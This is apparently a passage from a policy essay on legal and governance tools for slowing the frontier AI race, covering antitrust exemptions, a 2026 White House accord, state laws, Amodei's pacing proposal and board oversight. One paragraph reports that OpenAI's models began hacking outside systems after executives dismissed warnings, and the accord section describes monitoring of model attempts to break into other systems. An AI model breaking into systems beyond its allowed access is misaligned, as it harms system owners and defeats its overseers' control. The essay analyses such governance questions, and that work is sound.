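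Joint bargaining with a union is one lawful way for ordinary firms to agree on restraint, and it may suit the automation race. American law gives employers some protection from competition suits when they bargain this way. In 2023 the Hollywood writers' union reached an agreement with an alliance of rival studios that barred every studio from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. A similar agreement across the five insurers would avoid the weakness of bargaining with one insurer at a time. But it would need a union strong enough to get all five to negotiate, and most office workers in the United States have no union.

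### Exemptions, and who would benefit

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) returned to the problem after Anthropic raised the idea of a verified pause. Felstead's earlier paper suggested new exemptions modelled on existing laws that protect information sharing and joint research. One such American law, from 1984, spares registered research ventures from triple damages. It helps companies that want to do research together, but it is poorly suited to a pact to do less research.

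Regulators could also publish guidance, though this would not stop subscribers from suing either. The two American competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and asked for comments on replacing them in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, urged them to focus on whether a collaboration harms consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause would have trouble passing that test unless the agencies counted an avoided disaster as a benefit to consumers.

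AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration says the companies want to keep newcomers out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

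The two requests are consistent. If only the leading developers slowed down, less careful ones would catch up, so a leader that sincerely feared a disaster would want a pact now and, later, a law that bound everyone. But a leader that wanted to protect its profits would ask for the same things, so the requests are weak evidence of motive.

Gan's model partly supports the critics. The common rule that cuts the danger so sharply sets the pace that maximises the developers' joint payoff, as a cartel would. That payoff excludes customers' losses from waiting for better AI and the public's losses in a catastrophe, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only the speed of capability research, left companies competing on price, expired after a few years and required an outside body to check compliance.

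Gan also describes an arrangement that would slow the race without a limit on speed. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger from its own research. In the model, developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that real releases fall short of this, because developers publish late, keep some work private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

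### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

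1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including any attempt to break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

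The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

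The board committee could be the most useful layer. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It would be harder to keep information from a committee that heard directly from auditors. Directors who ignored the committee's reports would also be more exposed to an oversight claim, because shareholders could point to a specific warning. But the accord does not clearly give the committee power to halt a release, as OpenAI's existing safety committee can. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee's members would depend on the founder's votes for their board seats.

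Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it lets each developer choose how much computing power to use for capability research. Audits may make each model safer, but a developer still gains as much as before by being first.

This is a convincing objection to the accord as a way to slow development, though Gan's model leaves out one way the accord might help. Fudenberg and Koh found that developers can sustain a slower pace more easily when rivals can see their internal progress, and the accord brings outside auditors into each company. But the auditors would need to report how fast the company was moving and tell its competitors, and the accord doesn't require them to do either.

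### Laws in force and proposed speed limits

Voluntary promises have sometimes become law. GovAI credits safety frameworks like Anthropic's with helping to lay the foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. That is a good argument for a company to make promises on its own, even if rivals ignore them at first.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This lets the state enforce promises that were previously voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, since they can't be penalized for breaking commitments they left out of the framework.

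American officials have delayed models more directly. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. These episodes show that a government can hold back a frontier model at short notice. But officials acted case by case, with few published rules, so no developer could count on its rivals being delayed as long.

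Amodei proposed a more general scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and the overall pace of the frontier.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Limit on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Only if regulators restrict or withdraw a model |
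| SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with faster reports of accidents | None |
| Export controls | Officials used them in 2026 | Restrict access to particular models | Temporary, for one company at a time |
| Amodei's federal scheme | Proposal | Audits, evaluators and a wait before new models help build others | 60 to 90 days for each frontier model |
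| Automation tax | Proposal by economists | Pay for each automated task | Slows automation, not model releases |

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Amodei's wider strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front and sets an example that others copy. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low.

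An American limit on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes restricting their access to advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. This could let American developers move more cautiously for a while, though nobody knows how long.

### Whether boards would support the rules and obey them

Directors can justify supporting a binding rule more easily than waiting alone. If a rule slows every developer, an ordinary company's board can honestly expect its shareholders to benefit, because the company avoids a shared disaster without losing customers to a rival. But this depends on the rule's details. The five insurers' directors, for example, would have trouble explaining their support for an automation tax unless the government returned the revenue to the industry.

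A benefit charter allows a board to support a rule that costs shareholders money, but does not require it to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, has helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws, while Anthropic has given $20 million to one that campaigns for AI regulation. Investors who want a slower race might achieve more by asking companies what they lobby for than by asking for another report on AI risks.

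A company's internal arrangements can make a rule harder to break once it is in force. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, protects them from retaliation and gives the board a summary every quarter. This kind of oversight works best when the rule specifies a number. Directors may struggle to tell whether safeguards are adequate, but they can easily find out whether engineers used a new model for research before a 60-day wait ended.

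The threat of a shareholder suit matters most when fines are small. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on AI, but a director of a Delaware company who knowingly chose to break the rule and pay the fine would be disloyal to the company, and shareholders could sue. That threat is weaker at SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas. Texas lets listed companies block such suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the stock, and few people apart from Musk own that much of SpaceX.
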